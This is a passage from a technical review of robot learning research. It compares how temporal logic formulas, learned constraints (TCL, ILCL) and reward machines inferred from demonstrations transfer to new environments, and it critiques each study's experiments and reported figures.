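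The source formula itself therefore didn't transfer. Its green region was $x$ from 3 to 4 and $y$ from 3 to 5, while the target's was $x$ from 5 to 6 and $y$ from 6 to 7. A robot following the old formula would have gone to the wrong place. The drying rule could stay the same because a sensor reported each tile's colour, but Xu and Topcu's formulas use coordinates.

The robot transfers a table of estimates of how good each action is for every combination of its position, its stage in the task and the readings of two clocks. When it starts the target task, it copies the estimates from the corresponding stage and most similar clock readings in the source task. It matches positions relative to the region it is looking for, so a tile two columns left of the new green region gets the estimates for the tile two columns left of the old one.

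In the second pair of tasks, the grid grows from 5×5 to 7×7. The robot earns 100 for each time unit in a green region but has to return to a blue region every 8 time units in the source task and every 10 in the target. If it breaks this rule, it loses 800 and the run ends. The target has two blue regions, and the robot must always return to the same one, so the inferred formula repeats the source pattern for each region and joins the two with "or". The table shows averages over ten runs.

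| What the robot uses in the target | First pair, episodes to optimal policy | Second pair, episodes to exceed 1,000 reward | Second pair, episodes to optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five positions, no formula | 834,590 | Not reported | Over 2 million |
| Inferred formula | 13,850 | 1,540 | About 6,000 |
| Inferred formula and transferred values | 2,220 | 610 | About 6,000 |

In the first pair, the formula reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 60, and the transferred values reduced it by a further factor of 6. Most of the reduction therefore came from the formula, which the robot had fitted to its own runs in the target, taking only the arrangement of operators from the source.

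These counts also appear to leave out the 10,000 practice episodes in the target, since the fastest method needed only 2,220. Including them gives 23,850 episodes with the formula alone and 12,220 with the transferred values, so the transfer halves the total instead of dividing it by six. Learning the source task takes additional time, which is worthwhile only if the robot needed to learn that task anyway or can reuse the values several times.

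Transfer helped less in the second pair of tasks. The transferred values gave the robot a faster start, but it reached the optimal policy no sooner. Xu and Topcu say the benefit depends on how similar the tasks are, but two pairs are too few to show how quickly it shrinks as tasks become less similar. They acknowledge that their similarity test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that formulas inferred from early practice may be incomplete or biased.

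A poor formula can be worse than none. Without its preference for specific formulas, the algorithm chose a yellow region more than three times as large in the first target task. With this vaguer formula, the robot learned faster at first but still hadn't found the optimal policy after two million episodes. Without any formula, it found the optimal policy in fewer than one million.

The baseline's history of five positions spans only four time units, so it can't confirm a stay of five, let alone keep a record of one on the way to the yellow region. A fairer baseline would have had a longer memory or a clock. Xu and Topcu could also have transferred ordinary values without a formula, using the same alignment of regions, to see how much the logic contributed. Every method received the true reward for the new task, so the experiment doesn't compare learned formulas with learned rewards.

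### Searching without a list of candidates

The drying rule came from a list of 930 formulas generated by a hand-designed grammar. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead searched all finite automata that read the four colours. There are infinitely many, so they looked for one with the lowest total of its size in bits and a measure of how surprising the demonstrations would be if it were the task. The size term helps counteract the preference for very strict rules, because a list of permitted runs usually takes more bits than a general rule.

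The algorithm searches by guessing which runs would have failed. In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water and then visits a drying tile instead of going straight to the charger. That detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava. The algorithm therefore labels the direct route a failure, looks for a small automaton consistent with that label, and repeats the process with any behavior that is still surprising.

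With one unfinished demonstration and built-in rules for recharging and lava, the search found a likely automaton in fewer than six iterations. It took longer with two complete demonstrations and no built-in rules, but again learned the drying rule. Ignoring blank tiles and treating repeated colours as one helped the algorithm by steering it away from rules that depend on counting.

However, both automata differed slightly from the true one in what the robot may do after visiting a certain tile. On this map, with a limit of 15 steps, that tile was effectively a dead end, so the robot's behaviour gave almost no evidence about what should happen next. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour on one map, a learner needs other information to tell them apart.

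These differences could matter on another map. Suppose one automaton allows the robot to get wet after recharging and another forbids it. Both lead to the same runs when the charger is in a far corner, but if a new layout puts the charger on an island, only the first lets the robot leave.

The missing information could come from language. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a written description of the task. Their algorithm asks the model whether particular sequences of colours, such as red followed by blue, are acceptable, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. They had earlier asked language models to write a whole automaton, but the results seemed almost random.

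The experiments used the same kind of gridworld and two demonstrations. Without questions to the model, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the iterations allowed. Asking more questions, up to 32 per iteration, generally improved the score. Allowing the model to answer "unsure" also helped, because otherwise its reasoning often expressed uncertainty before it made up an answer.

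The demonstrations were still necessary. Even when the description contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. When the description left out the drying rule, the better of two search methods could largely make up for the omission by using the demonstrations.

Many runs recovered the true automaton, but others found one nearly indistinguishable from it given these demonstrations and this map. The score measures only how simple the automaton is and how well it explains behaviour on the source map, so a good score doesn't guarantee the right behaviour elsewhere. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that they studied only one setting, and they didn't test the automata in another layout.

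People may also leave rules out of their descriptions. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared people's responses with the 12 rules behind a set of pre-generated examples. Only three of these rules appeared in more than 20% of the formal specifications that people provided. More people followed each rule in their demonstrations than included it in a formal or written description. This is a good reason to combine language with demonstrations, though the study didn't test whether the inferred rules work in new layouts.

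### Tests beyond the demonstrated task

A more recent experiment shows that composition can work well when the formula is correct. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a simulated point robot learned from 10,000 scripted demonstrations, each leading to one of four regions. A user then supplied a formula that combined several regions. The robot generated 32 short action sequences at a time and used a small network to help choose among them according to the formula. It satisfied every instruction, with one to five goals in each. But it had already seen how to reach each region, and it didn't have to infer the formula.

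*ILCL* tests formulas that the learner had to infer. Its method is a game like Kim and colleagues', except that a genetic algorithm builds temporal logic constraints without a fixed template. The method outperformed earlier ones at learning and transferring constraints on four simulated tasks, and its constraints transferred to a real peg-insertion task.

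## Carrying, wiping and insertion rules reused on robot arms

The peg insertion in *ILCL* is one of the few tests in which a learned rule guided a physical robot arm. Minwoo Cho, Jaehwi Jang and Daehyung Park developed ILCL in Park's group at KAIST, a South Korean university. Two years earlier, Jang, Minjae Song and Park had introduced transferable constraint learning (TCL) in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. TCL learns rules about a single moment, such as how far an object on a tray may tilt, whereas ILCL learns rules that depend on what has already happened, such as not touching a surface before reaching the start line.

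### Taking the task out of a learned reward

Most of the constraint learners so far received the task reward. TCL receives only a list of features that the task reward may depend on, and learns the reward itself. It first uses maximum entropy IRL to learn an overall reward $r$ from the demonstrations, and splits this into two parts:

$$r = r_p + r_c.$$

The task part $r_p$ may use only the listed features. The remainder $r_c$ may use the whole state and becomes the constraint, with $-r_c$ as its cost function.

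A learned reward can be split into a task reward and a remainder in many ways that add up to the same total. Suppose IRL has learned a reward of 10 at the office desk and −3 on a wet tile, and the only task feature is whether the robot is at the desk. If the task reward is 4, the remainder includes a bonus of 6 for the desk, which will still draw the robot there when its next errand is in the mail room. If the task reward is 10, the remainder contains only the wet-tile penalty, which is worth keeping for the next errand.

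TCL therefore looks for the task part that explains as much of the behaviour as it can. If $\pi$ is the policy for the full reward and $\pi_p$ the policy for the task part, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training a separate policy for every candidate would take too long, so Jang and colleagues use an approximation. They estimate the long-term value of each action under both rewards from the same runs, those of the full policy. The estimates for the task part therefore assume that the robot will follow the full policy from the next step on.

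In a new environment, the user supplies a new task reward and the robot trains a policy under the learned cost. The cost limit is the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so all demonstrated steps are allowed. One clumsy step can therefore loosen the limit for the whole new task. Jang and colleagues describe this as a limit on each step, but their objective applies it to the average cost per step, which is looser still.

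The algorithm also searches for a new multiplier for the cost. Hugessen and colleagues later recommended doing much the same for learned penalties but didn't test this in a new environment, so TCL's experiments provide some evidence on whether it works there.

### A tray, a wall and a curved surface

Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three tasks in a two-dimensional simulator. For each task, a policy trained with the true rule provided 32 demonstrations.

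| Task | True rule | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object on a tray | Keep the object within 15° of upright | Two new objects, and new starts and goals |
| Following a wall | Stay between 0.1 and 0.15 units from it | 100 walls with new curves |
| Wiping a surface | Press with a force of at least 0.8 | 100 surfaces with new curves |

TCL was compared with five other methods, including Anwar and colleagues' ICRL, a GAIL penalty and a simple rule that keeps every feature within the range seen in the demonstrations. Four of the five received a predefined task reward, so TCL had less information about the task than those four did.

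TCL had the lowest violation rate in all the new environments and usually reached the goal. In the tray task, each method was tested in 6,000 environments, and a run succeeded if the tray and the object reached the goal with the object still upright. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. Its largest reported lead over ICRL, the next best method, was 72%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. ICRL's success rate dropped sharply when the object changed.

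The GAIL penalty failed in both of the ways seen in the Ant experiments. With the tray, the arm rarely succeeded, apparently because the penalty forbade too much. In the other two tasks, the arm often reached the goal but broke the rule on the way.

Because the objects are new, the tray task tests transfer to new dynamics as well as new goals. TCL's inputs include how fast the object is tipping, so its constraint could have excluded states from which the original bar-shaped object was bound to fall. That would have made the constraint specific to the bar, as Qadri and colleagues' tube result suggests. The high success rate with other shapes indicates that any such dependence did little harm here.

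In another experiment, Jang and colleagues examined the learned constraints directly. After 100 demonstrations of a simple reaching task, they sampled each method's constraint in 100 random environments and measured its correlation with the true task reward. The correlation was close to zero for TCL but high for the other methods, which suggests that their constraints still contained part of the old task. TCL's constraint also had the highest correlation with the true constraint. These correlations are more informative about the constraints than a success rate, which also depends on how good the policy is.

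However, the choice of features made it easy to separate the task from the rule. In the wall and wiping tasks, the true task reward depended only on the distance to the goal, which was the only feature the task part could use. In the tray task, the listed features were the positions of the tray and the goal. The rules depended instead on the object's angle, the distance to the wall and the contact force. If the demonstrator had also been saving energy, TCL would have had to put that preference into the constraint, because the task part couldn't express it. If the rule had concerned the distance to the goal, some of it could have ended up in the task part. The user therefore needs to know which features the task depends on, but not their weights.

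Two tests used a Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In the first, the arm carried a bar-shaped object on a tray, and TCL learned a constraint from 16 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The policy that produced the demonstrations had trained for six hours, and each algorithm trained on the real robot for two hours. Whenever the object fell, a motor with wires put it back on the tray, which took up to 17 seconds. Under the learned constraint, the arm carried both the bar and a new T-shaped object without large tilts, but Jang and colleagues don't report a success rate.

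In the second test, the arm pushed a ball along a curved wall while keeping its tool 9 to 11 cm from the wall. (The printed cost function swaps the two limits, so it would penalise every distance.) The demonstrations and training took place in a simulator, and the arm then ran the finished policy on a real wall. It kept the required distance and delivered the ball, but the paper again reports no success rate.

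### Searching for a rule about order

The three rules in the table apply at every moment, but some tasks have stages. A person wiping a surface lifts the cloth, moves it to the dirty part and only then presses down, so pressing from the same position can be wrong at first and right later. TCL's constraint assigns the same cost in both cases unless the robot's state records which stage it has reached.

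ILCL learns a temporal logic formula that can express such a rule. Each basic part of the formula compares one number in the robot's state with a threshold, such as "the distance to the red region is more than 0.2". The algorithm combines these comparisons with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and represents the formula as a tree with the comparisons at the leaves and the operators above them. In a game like Kim and colleagues', one player searches for formulas and the other trains policies that obey them.

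Each candidate formula $\phi$ receives a fitness score:

$$F(\phi)=\frac{\text{learner's runs that break }\phi}{\text{all the learner's runs}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration satisfies }\phi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If every demonstration satisfies the formula and 80 of the learner's 100 runs break it, the score is 0.8. If even one demonstration breaks it, the score is zero, whereas the scoring rule that found the drying rule could tolerate a mistake in the demonstrations.

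The score also favours strict formulas, because adding a condition that all the demonstrations happen to satisfy can only raise it. Cho and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to $(n-2)^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes in the tree.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering the best ones:

1. It starts with simple formulas that contain one or two comparisons, and adds some larger random ones. A state with $\kappa$ numbers gives $6\kappa + 8\kappa^2$ simple formulas, or 4,004 for the 22 numbers in the peg task. To save time, the algorithm uses only some of the numbers.
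2. For each formula, an optimiser looks for the thresholds that give the highest score.
3. The best formulas become parents. The algorithm swaps branches between two of them, replaces or removes a node, or inserts a new operator.
4. The search stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every other run, or after a maximum of four or five steps.

The policy player's actions must then depend on how much of the formula the robot has already satisfied, so ILCL converts the formula into a finite automaton and adds the automaton's state to the robot's state, as with the reward machine in the coffee errand. For the rule "avoid blue until you reach green", the automaton records whether the robot has reached green yet.

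Another difficulty is that the learner judges the formula only at the end of a run, so it can't immediately tell which steps were at fault. Cho and colleagues first give the whole run $\xi$ a cost between 0 and 1:

$$C(\xi)=\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\xi\text{ breaks }\phi]+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\min(m,\Upsilon)}{\Upsilon},$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the run breaks the formula, or zero if it doesn't, $\Upsilon$ is a cap on this margin and $\alpha$ is a weight. Each step then receives the average cost of all the stored runs that contain it.

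Suppose the learner has stored ten runs, five of which enter blue too early and have a cost of 0.6 each. A first step shared by all ten runs gets a cost of 0.3. A step into blue that appears only in the five bad runs gets 0.6, and a step around blue that appears only in the good runs gets 0. The learner can therefore identify which turn to avoid, although it also assigns some cost to the harmless first step.

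The game doesn't always converge to one formula, so ILCL ends up with several and keeps the one whose policy produces actions closest to the demonstrator's.

### Larger maps, wavy surfaces and tilted holes

Cho and colleagues tested four rules in simulation, each time changing the environment but keeping the same robot and kind of task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Rule | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
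| Navigation, first rule | 20 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | A workspace 1.5 times as large, with different regions |
| Navigation, second rule | 20 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | The same |
| Wiping | 100 | Don't touch the surface before the start point, then keep pressing | Wavy surfaces |
| Inserting a thin peg into a shallow hole | 100 | Once the peg has tilted, keep it against the hole, and against the gripper's jaw until it is in | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way, after at most 10° in the demonstrations |

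They learned ten formulas for each navigation rule and five for each of the other two. For every formula, they trained a new policy in each of ten new navigation environments, or four for the other tasks, and recorded 1,000 runs per policy.

The competing methods were ICRL, TCL, Kim and colleagues' multi-task method and two hierarchical imitation methods, which divide behaviour into phases. In the new environments, each of them broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL, a hierarchical version of Fu and colleagues' reward learner, on the wiping task. That result isn't very impressive, because the robot often got stuck at the start and earned little reward.

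ILCL had the lowest violation rate on all four rules and usually earned a high task reward. But it broke the true rule in 63.3% of the peg insertions. Even in its training environments, its violation rate reached 32.5% on the first navigation rule.

These counts are strict because a single bad step makes the whole run a violation. In the TCL experiments, Jang and colleagues instead counted the share of bad steps. If each of 50 steps had an independent 4% chance of breaking the rule, the violation rate would be 4% by their measure and 87% by ILCL's. So TCL's low rates in their paper and very high rates in the ILCL paper don't necessarily conflict.

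Cho and colleagues note that ILCL's violations in the peg task were small on average, and attribute them to the multiplier used in training, which lets the policy accept small violations in return for more reward. The formula itself doesn't allow this trade, but the robot learns it through a cost, so the rule is less strict in practice.

### Was the formula wrong, or the policy?

Cho and colleagues also report an average violation rate of 7.8%. They calculated it from one example formula for each of the four rules, using 1,000 runs that already satisfied the learned formula. The rate therefore measures how often a robot that obeys the learned formula still breaks the true one, not how often the trained robots broke it.

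| Rule | Violations of the true rule among runs that satisfied the learned formula | Reward relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first rule | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation, second rule | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The last row and the 63.3% violation rate together suggest what went wrong in the peg task. If the example formula is typical, 11.2% of the runs that satisfied it broke the true rule. For 63.3% of all runs to break the true rule, at most about 41% can have satisfied the learned formula, even if every other run broke the true rule. Most of the failures would then come from policies that didn't obey their own learned formula. The rule may therefore have transferred fairly well while the training in the new environment failed.

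This measure can detect a formula that permits too much, but it is poor at detecting one that forbids too much. A formula that allowed only one way of inserting the peg would score 0% as long as that way was safe. Comparing the formulas directly is a better way to find that kind of error. The table gives the peg formulas in words, with angles measured from the hole.

| Part of the rule | True formula | Learned formula |
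|---|---|---|
| At some moment, the peg's tilt is | above 34.88° | between 34.68° and 39.44° |
| From then on, its distance from the hole stays below | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Its distance from the jaw stays below | 0.0053 | 0.0055 |
| The jaw condition ends once the tilt falls below | 4.217° | 0.241° |

The true rule doesn't include the upper limit of 39.44°. The algorithm probably added it because the demonstrations satisfied it and some of the learner's runs didn't. The size penalty should have discouraged this, since the limit adds two nodes to a tree of nine and raises $(n-2)^2$ from 49 to 81, but the algorithm kept it.

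The extra limit may do less harm than it appears to, because the formula only requires the peg to be in the range at some moment. A peg that starts at 50° and slowly turns upright passes through the range, and satisfies the formula if it keeps contact from then on. The limit would matter for a faster robot that turned the peg from 45° to 30° in a single step.

The difference in the last row could matter more. Under the true rule, the jaw may let go once the peg is within about 4° of its final angle, but the learned formula requires it to stay in contact until the peg is within a quarter of a degree. A robot that lets go at 2° from the final angle therefore breaks the learned formula but not the true rule.

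Both of these errors make the learned formula stricter, so they can't explain the 11.2% of runs that broke the true rule. Those violations must come from the thresholds that are slightly too loose, such as 0.0055 instead of 0.0053.

The second navigation formula has a different flaw. The true formula is $\Diamond(\textit{red}\wedge\Diamond(\textit{green}\wedge\Diamond\,\textit{blue}))$, and the learned one, with its thresholds left out, is

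$$\big((\Diamond\,\textit{blue})\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{green}\big)\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{red}.$$

When the regions are well apart and the robot starts outside them, both formulas require red, green and blue in that order. But under the usual definition of "until", a robot that starts in red satisfies the learned formula without going anywhere else, because "until red" is already satisfied. This difference can't show up in demonstrations that never start in red, but it could appear on a new map.

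These errors are at least visible, so an engineer who knew the task could delete the 39.44° limit in a few seconds. If a neural network like the one in ICRL had learned the same limit, finding it would have taken many tests, and removing it would probably have required more training.

### What the rivals lacked

ICRL, TCL and Kim and colleagues' method all learn a cost for a single state and action. Such a cost can't express "avoid blue until you reach green" without a memory of whether the robot has already reached green. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same features related to the true rules, but none of these features recorded that. The three methods' failure on the navigation tasks therefore doesn't show that they learned badly.

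A fairer comparison would have used a numerical cost function with the same memory as the formula's automaton. If that function had transferred equally well, the advantage would come from memory, not logic, as in Littman and colleagues' example. But a person who supplies exactly the right memory has already told the learner much of the rule. ILCL finds the memory and the thresholds together, which is the main claim its results support.

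It is less clear whether the wiping rule requires memory. On the project page for *ILCL*, the rule is to avoid contact until the roller reaches the start point and to press afterwards, which depends on the past. Elsewhere, Cho and colleagues describe it as pressing while the roller is between the start and the goal and avoiding contact otherwise. A cost function without memory could express this second version, because the robot's state includes its position relative to both points. The two versions differ if, for example, the roller begins between the two points and first has to go back to the start.

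Thresholds learned with the hole tilted by 10° could still apply at 90° largely because the positions and angles of the peg and gripper were measured relative to the hole. An angle of 35° therefore meant the same in a level hole and in one turned by 90°. If the robot had measured the angle from the floor, the learned thresholds would have been wrong by as much as the hole had turned. The robot mainly had to relearn how to move the peg when gravity pulled on it from another direction. Similarly, the navigating robot measured its distance from the nearest region of each colour, and the wiping robot measured its contact force. The other methods received the same measurements, so these can't explain ILCL's lead.

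Cho and colleagues learned the formula in simulation, then tested it on the real arm with holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25°. A camera tracked printed markers on the gripper and the hole. For each hole, they trained a new policy on the arm for four hours, within 10,000 steps. At five commands per second, 10,000 steps take only about half an hour, so most of the four hours must have been spent on other things, such as resets and computation. The arm inserted the peg in all three holes and kept it in contact with the hole.

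They call this test qualitative and report neither a success rate nor a comparison with another method. The test shows that the learned rule can guide a real insertion, but the violation rate in simulation was 63.3%, so the number of failed attempts would have been useful. If each new angle took four hours, a factory might also prefer to write the short formula by hand.

### Pruning and checking the rules

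Park still regards compliance with rules as an open problem. In the abstract of a May talk, published in KAIST's *2026 Spring MO Seminar* (2026), he wrote that current robot policies often fail to comply consistently with safety constraints. In *Research Highlight*, Park (2026) places TCL and ILCL in a line of work that goes back to a 2019 method for learning constraints that apply to only part of a task. He also describes SuReNav, a navigation system for cases where the constraints leave no route. It still avoids the regions under hard constraints, and it crosses as little as possible of the least risky remaining regions. A robot that takes a learned rule into a new building could need something similar, since an over-conservative rule can easily block the only route.

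Methods from other groups could catch an error like the 39.44° limit. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn rules from video with depth measurements. Their method tracks a few points on each object. The rules can set either a minimum distance between a point and an object's centre or a minimum alignment between a pair of points and a fixed axis.

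The method assumes that the demonstrator moves the points as little as the rules allow, so if a demonstration takes a detour, some rule must be at its limit there. The algorithm looks for thresholds that make every demonstration approximately the best path nearby. It then removes any rule that is never at its limit or that can be loosened without making a difference. The method doesn't consider upper limits, such as a maximum angle.

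Each stage of a task can have its own thresholds, so the stages provide some of the memory that ILCL gets from its automaton. In one example, the method learns separate rules for three stages of a task in which a person turns a hammer and inserts it. Qiu and colleagues report that the method was safer and succeeded more often than other methods on tasks ranging from navigation to handling deformable objects.

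They also prove a bound on how much tracking errors can shift the thresholds. If the tracked distance that sets a threshold is 10 cm and the combined tracking error is at most 1 cm, the learned squared distance can be wrong by up to $2\times10\times1+1^2=21$ cm², plus any error from the learned model of how the points move. The robot could then use a limit of 10 cm when the true limit is 11 cm. The proof assumes that the tracking errors don't change which rules are at their limits.

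Another safeguard is to test each formula on runs not used to fit it. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to turn a video into temporal formulas with the numbers left blank. It then fits the thresholds and time limits to 70% of a set of successful robot runs and discards formulas that the remaining 30% don't support.

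This check would catch many accidental limits, but far from all. Suppose there are 100 successful runs and the algorithm sets an upper limit at the largest angle among the 70 it uses for fitting. There is a 70% chance that those 70 include the largest angle of all 100, in which case the other 30 runs all satisfy the limit. The check also can't detect a formula that permits too much, because it uses only successful runs. If every run comes from the same setting, a limit specific to that setting will also pass the check.

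Atasever and colleagues convert the formulas into a reward instead of using them as constraints. With this reward, the robot succeeded at some point in 85.8% of runs across four manipulation tasks and was still successful at the end in 67.0%. The tasks' own hand-designed rewards gave 81.5% and 59.5%, and reward code written by a language model gave 65.0% and 42.3%. So the formulas were useful for training, but these figures don't show how well they would work if the task changed.

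Li (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, carries over less numerical detail. Li uses "constraint" to mean a physical contact that guides the robot, such as a surface it can slide along, rather than a rule it must obey. From one demonstration, the robot learns the types of contact and their order, but not the exact path, the positions of the objects or the local shapes. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven real multi-stage tasks, including drawers, insertion puzzles and door locks with keys. This is stronger evidence from real robots than either KAIST method has provided, but the robot reproduced tasks it had seen, with objects in new positions and different local shapes. Li didn't set out to learn a safety rule that could be added to another task.

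## Reward machines learned from demonstrations

Li's robot learned the order of its contacts but not their positions. A reward machine splits a task in a similar way. The machine stores the order of the steps, and the labelling function identifies where on the map each step can happen. On a new map, only the labelling function should need to change.

### Coffee, then the desk

Suppose the office is a corridor of five tiles, with the desk at tile 1 and the coffee at tile 5. The robot starts at tile 3 and has to fetch coffee before going to the desk. The labelling function $L$ returns *desk* for tile 1, *coffee* for tile 5 and nothing for the other tiles. After every step, the machine reads the label of the new tile, updates its state and gives the robot its reward.

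| Step | Tile | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | None | $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | – |
| 1 | 4 | None | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | *coffee* | $u_1$ (has coffee) | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 4, 3, 2 | None | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | *desk* | End | 1 |

If the robot goes to the desk first, the machine is still in $u_0$, where *desk* has no effect, so the robot gets nothing.

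The right action therefore depends on the machine state as well as the tile. At tile 3, the robot should go right in $u_0$ and left in $u_1$. If $T$ gives the transition probabilities between tiles and $\delta$ gives the machine's next state, the pair of tile and machine state changes with probability

$$T'(s',u'\mid s,u,a)=\begin{cases}T(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta(u,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

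An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then treat each pair as a single state.

On another floor, the coffee might be at tile 2 and the desk at tile 7. The machine stays the same because its transitions don't refer to tiles, but the robot has to retrain. If $L$ is a list of tiles, someone also has to rewrite it, whereas a camera-based detector that recognises coffee makers might work on both floors.

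### Written by hand or inferred

The claim that a reward machine helps a robot learn and reuse what it has learned often appears alongside the claim that a reward machine inferred from demonstrations works in new environments. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from machines that the researchers supplied.

Toro Icarte and colleagues found that hand-written machines can greatly reduce the experience a robot needs. One of their methods, counterfactual reasoning, uses every step to learn about every machine state. When the robot reaches the desk without coffee, it gets no reward, but under the machine's rules the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in $u_1$. The robot can therefore learn about delivering coffee before it has ever picked any up.

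*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) measures how much reward machines help on a new task in three ways: performance before any further training, the number of training steps needed to reach acceptable performance, and total reward compared with that of an agent trained from scratch.

Reuse has limits even when the reward machine is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a policy that generalised to unseen tasks written in temporal logic, but said they didn't know how to do the same with reward machines.

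An inferred machine may also be wrong, and the methods that speed up training would then help the robot learn the wrong task faster, so the second claim needs its own evidence.

### What the experiments tested

Camacho, Varley and colleagues built reward machines from demonstrations of a simulated arm moving blocks (*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, 2021). Baert, Leroux and Simoens also inferred the events from images (*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, 2024). They used a related method on a real arm (*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, 2024). Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay took a more theoretical approach and worked out which machines can be identified from an expert's behaviour (*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, 2025).

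| Work | Labels | Tests | Unseen environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho and colleagues | Hand-coded | Stacking two blocks and placing three, in simulation | No |
| Baert and colleagues, reward machines | Learned from images | Five block tasks, in simulation | No |
| Baert and colleagues, probabilistic automata | Learned from positions | Block tasks on a real arm, and two simulated robots | No, but one block was missing |
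| Shehab and colleagues | Given | Two grids and two block-stacking tasks | No |

The journal version of the last work, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, adds a continuous robot arm and data from experiments with mice. *ILCL* comes closer to testing inferred automata in new environments, because it converted its learned formulas into automata and used them to train robots in new layouts.

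Camacho and colleagues gave their robot hand-coded detectors for facts such as whether it was holding a block and whether each block was in its bin. Each combination of facts that appeared in the demonstrations became a state of the reward machine, and states were linked if one followed the other. A state $u$ that is $d$ links from the goal has potential $\Phi(u)=\gamma^d$, and moving from $u$ to $u'$ gives the reward $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$.

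In the two-block task, the robot starts two links from the goal. With $\gamma=0.7$, its potential is 0.49. Picking up a block raises the potential to 0.7 and gives a reward of $0.7\times0.7-0.49=0$. A failed attempt to pick one up leaves the potential at 0.49 and gives a small penalty of $0.7\times0.49-0.49=-0.147$.

This is reward shaping, but it should cause no harm on a new map, because the machine calculates the potential from the state that the robot actually reaches. The shaped rewards that failed in the mirrored office contained the potentials of rooms the robot would have reached in the old office.

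When the robot had to place three blocks in their bins, the method needed about 2,000 training steps to find a good policy. The same learning algorithm with the shaped reward, but without the machine state as an input, needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate. (This is a fivefold difference, although the abstract gives it as sixfold.) A version with the machine state as an input and a reward only at the goal didn't find a good policy. These results show that the reward machine made training easier on the demonstrated task, but they don't measure transfer.

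Baert and colleagues learned reward machines from demonstrations without hand-coded detectors. Their algorithm groups similar images that occur often in the demonstrations and treats each group as a step of the task. A step counts as complete when the current image is close enough to a typical image from that step's group.

The algorithm inferred the correct reward machine for all five tasks, using between one and six demonstrations for each. Over ten training runs, robots generally learned as well with the inferred machine as with a hand-written one that used the blocks' true positions, but they earned less reward with the inferred machine when stacking three blocks. They placed three blocks more accurately with the inferred machine, but only because two of the ten runs with the hand-written machine failed.

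These learned labels may not transfer well. Each one compares an image of the table with images from the demonstrations, so a different table or camera angle could prevent the machine from recognising a completed step.

The real arm had to build two stacks of two blocks after nine demonstrations. The learned automaton allowed only the six orders that place each bottom block before the block above it. It also recorded how often the demonstrators had chosen each transition, so the robot could follow their preferred order. When the yellow block was missing, the robot twice chose another step that the automaton allowed. This shows that an inferred automaton can help with an interruption, but the test didn't change the target positions. Each step meant putting a particular block in a particular location, so moving the stacks elsewhere on the table would have required new labels.

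### When a habit becomes a step

Suppose the only way to the coffee crosses a carpet, and the labelling function reports *carpet*, *coffee* and *desk*. Every demonstration produces these three events in that order. A learner that treats each event as a step infers

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\textit{carpet}} u_1 \xrightarrow{\textit{coffee}} u_2 \xrightarrow{\textit{desk}} \text{end},$$

with a reward of 1 at the end. An event that a state doesn't expect has no effect.

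| Map | Events on the shortest route | Intended machine | Learned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *carpet, coffee, desk* | 1 | 1 |
| Carpet in a side room | *coffee, desk* | 1 | 0, unless the robot visits the carpet first |
| No carpet | *coffee, desk* | 1 | 0 on every route |

Even if the robot delivers the coffee on the last map, the machine stays in $u_0$. Every policy therefore earns zero reward, so training does not favour policies that fetch coffee. A better labelling function wouldn't help, because the labels are correct and the mistake is in the machine.

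More demonstrations on the source map wouldn't help either, since they would all cross the carpet. The learner needs a second map with another route, or someone to inspect the reward machine and delete its first step.

Some of the methods would make this mistake more easily than others. Baert and colleagues assume that demonstrators visit true sub-goals more often than other states. That works well for blocks, which stay where the demonstrator puts them. But a navigating robot also often passes through doorways and narrow passages, whether or not they matter to the task.

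Camacho and colleagues' machines are less vulnerable because each machine state consists of the current facts. If these include whether the robot is carrying coffee, a robot that skips the carpet still enters the state for carrying coffee once it picks the coffee up. The potential rises, so the robot gets a bonus for taking the shortcut. But this works only if the current facts determine how far the task has progressed.

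### What different behaviour reveals

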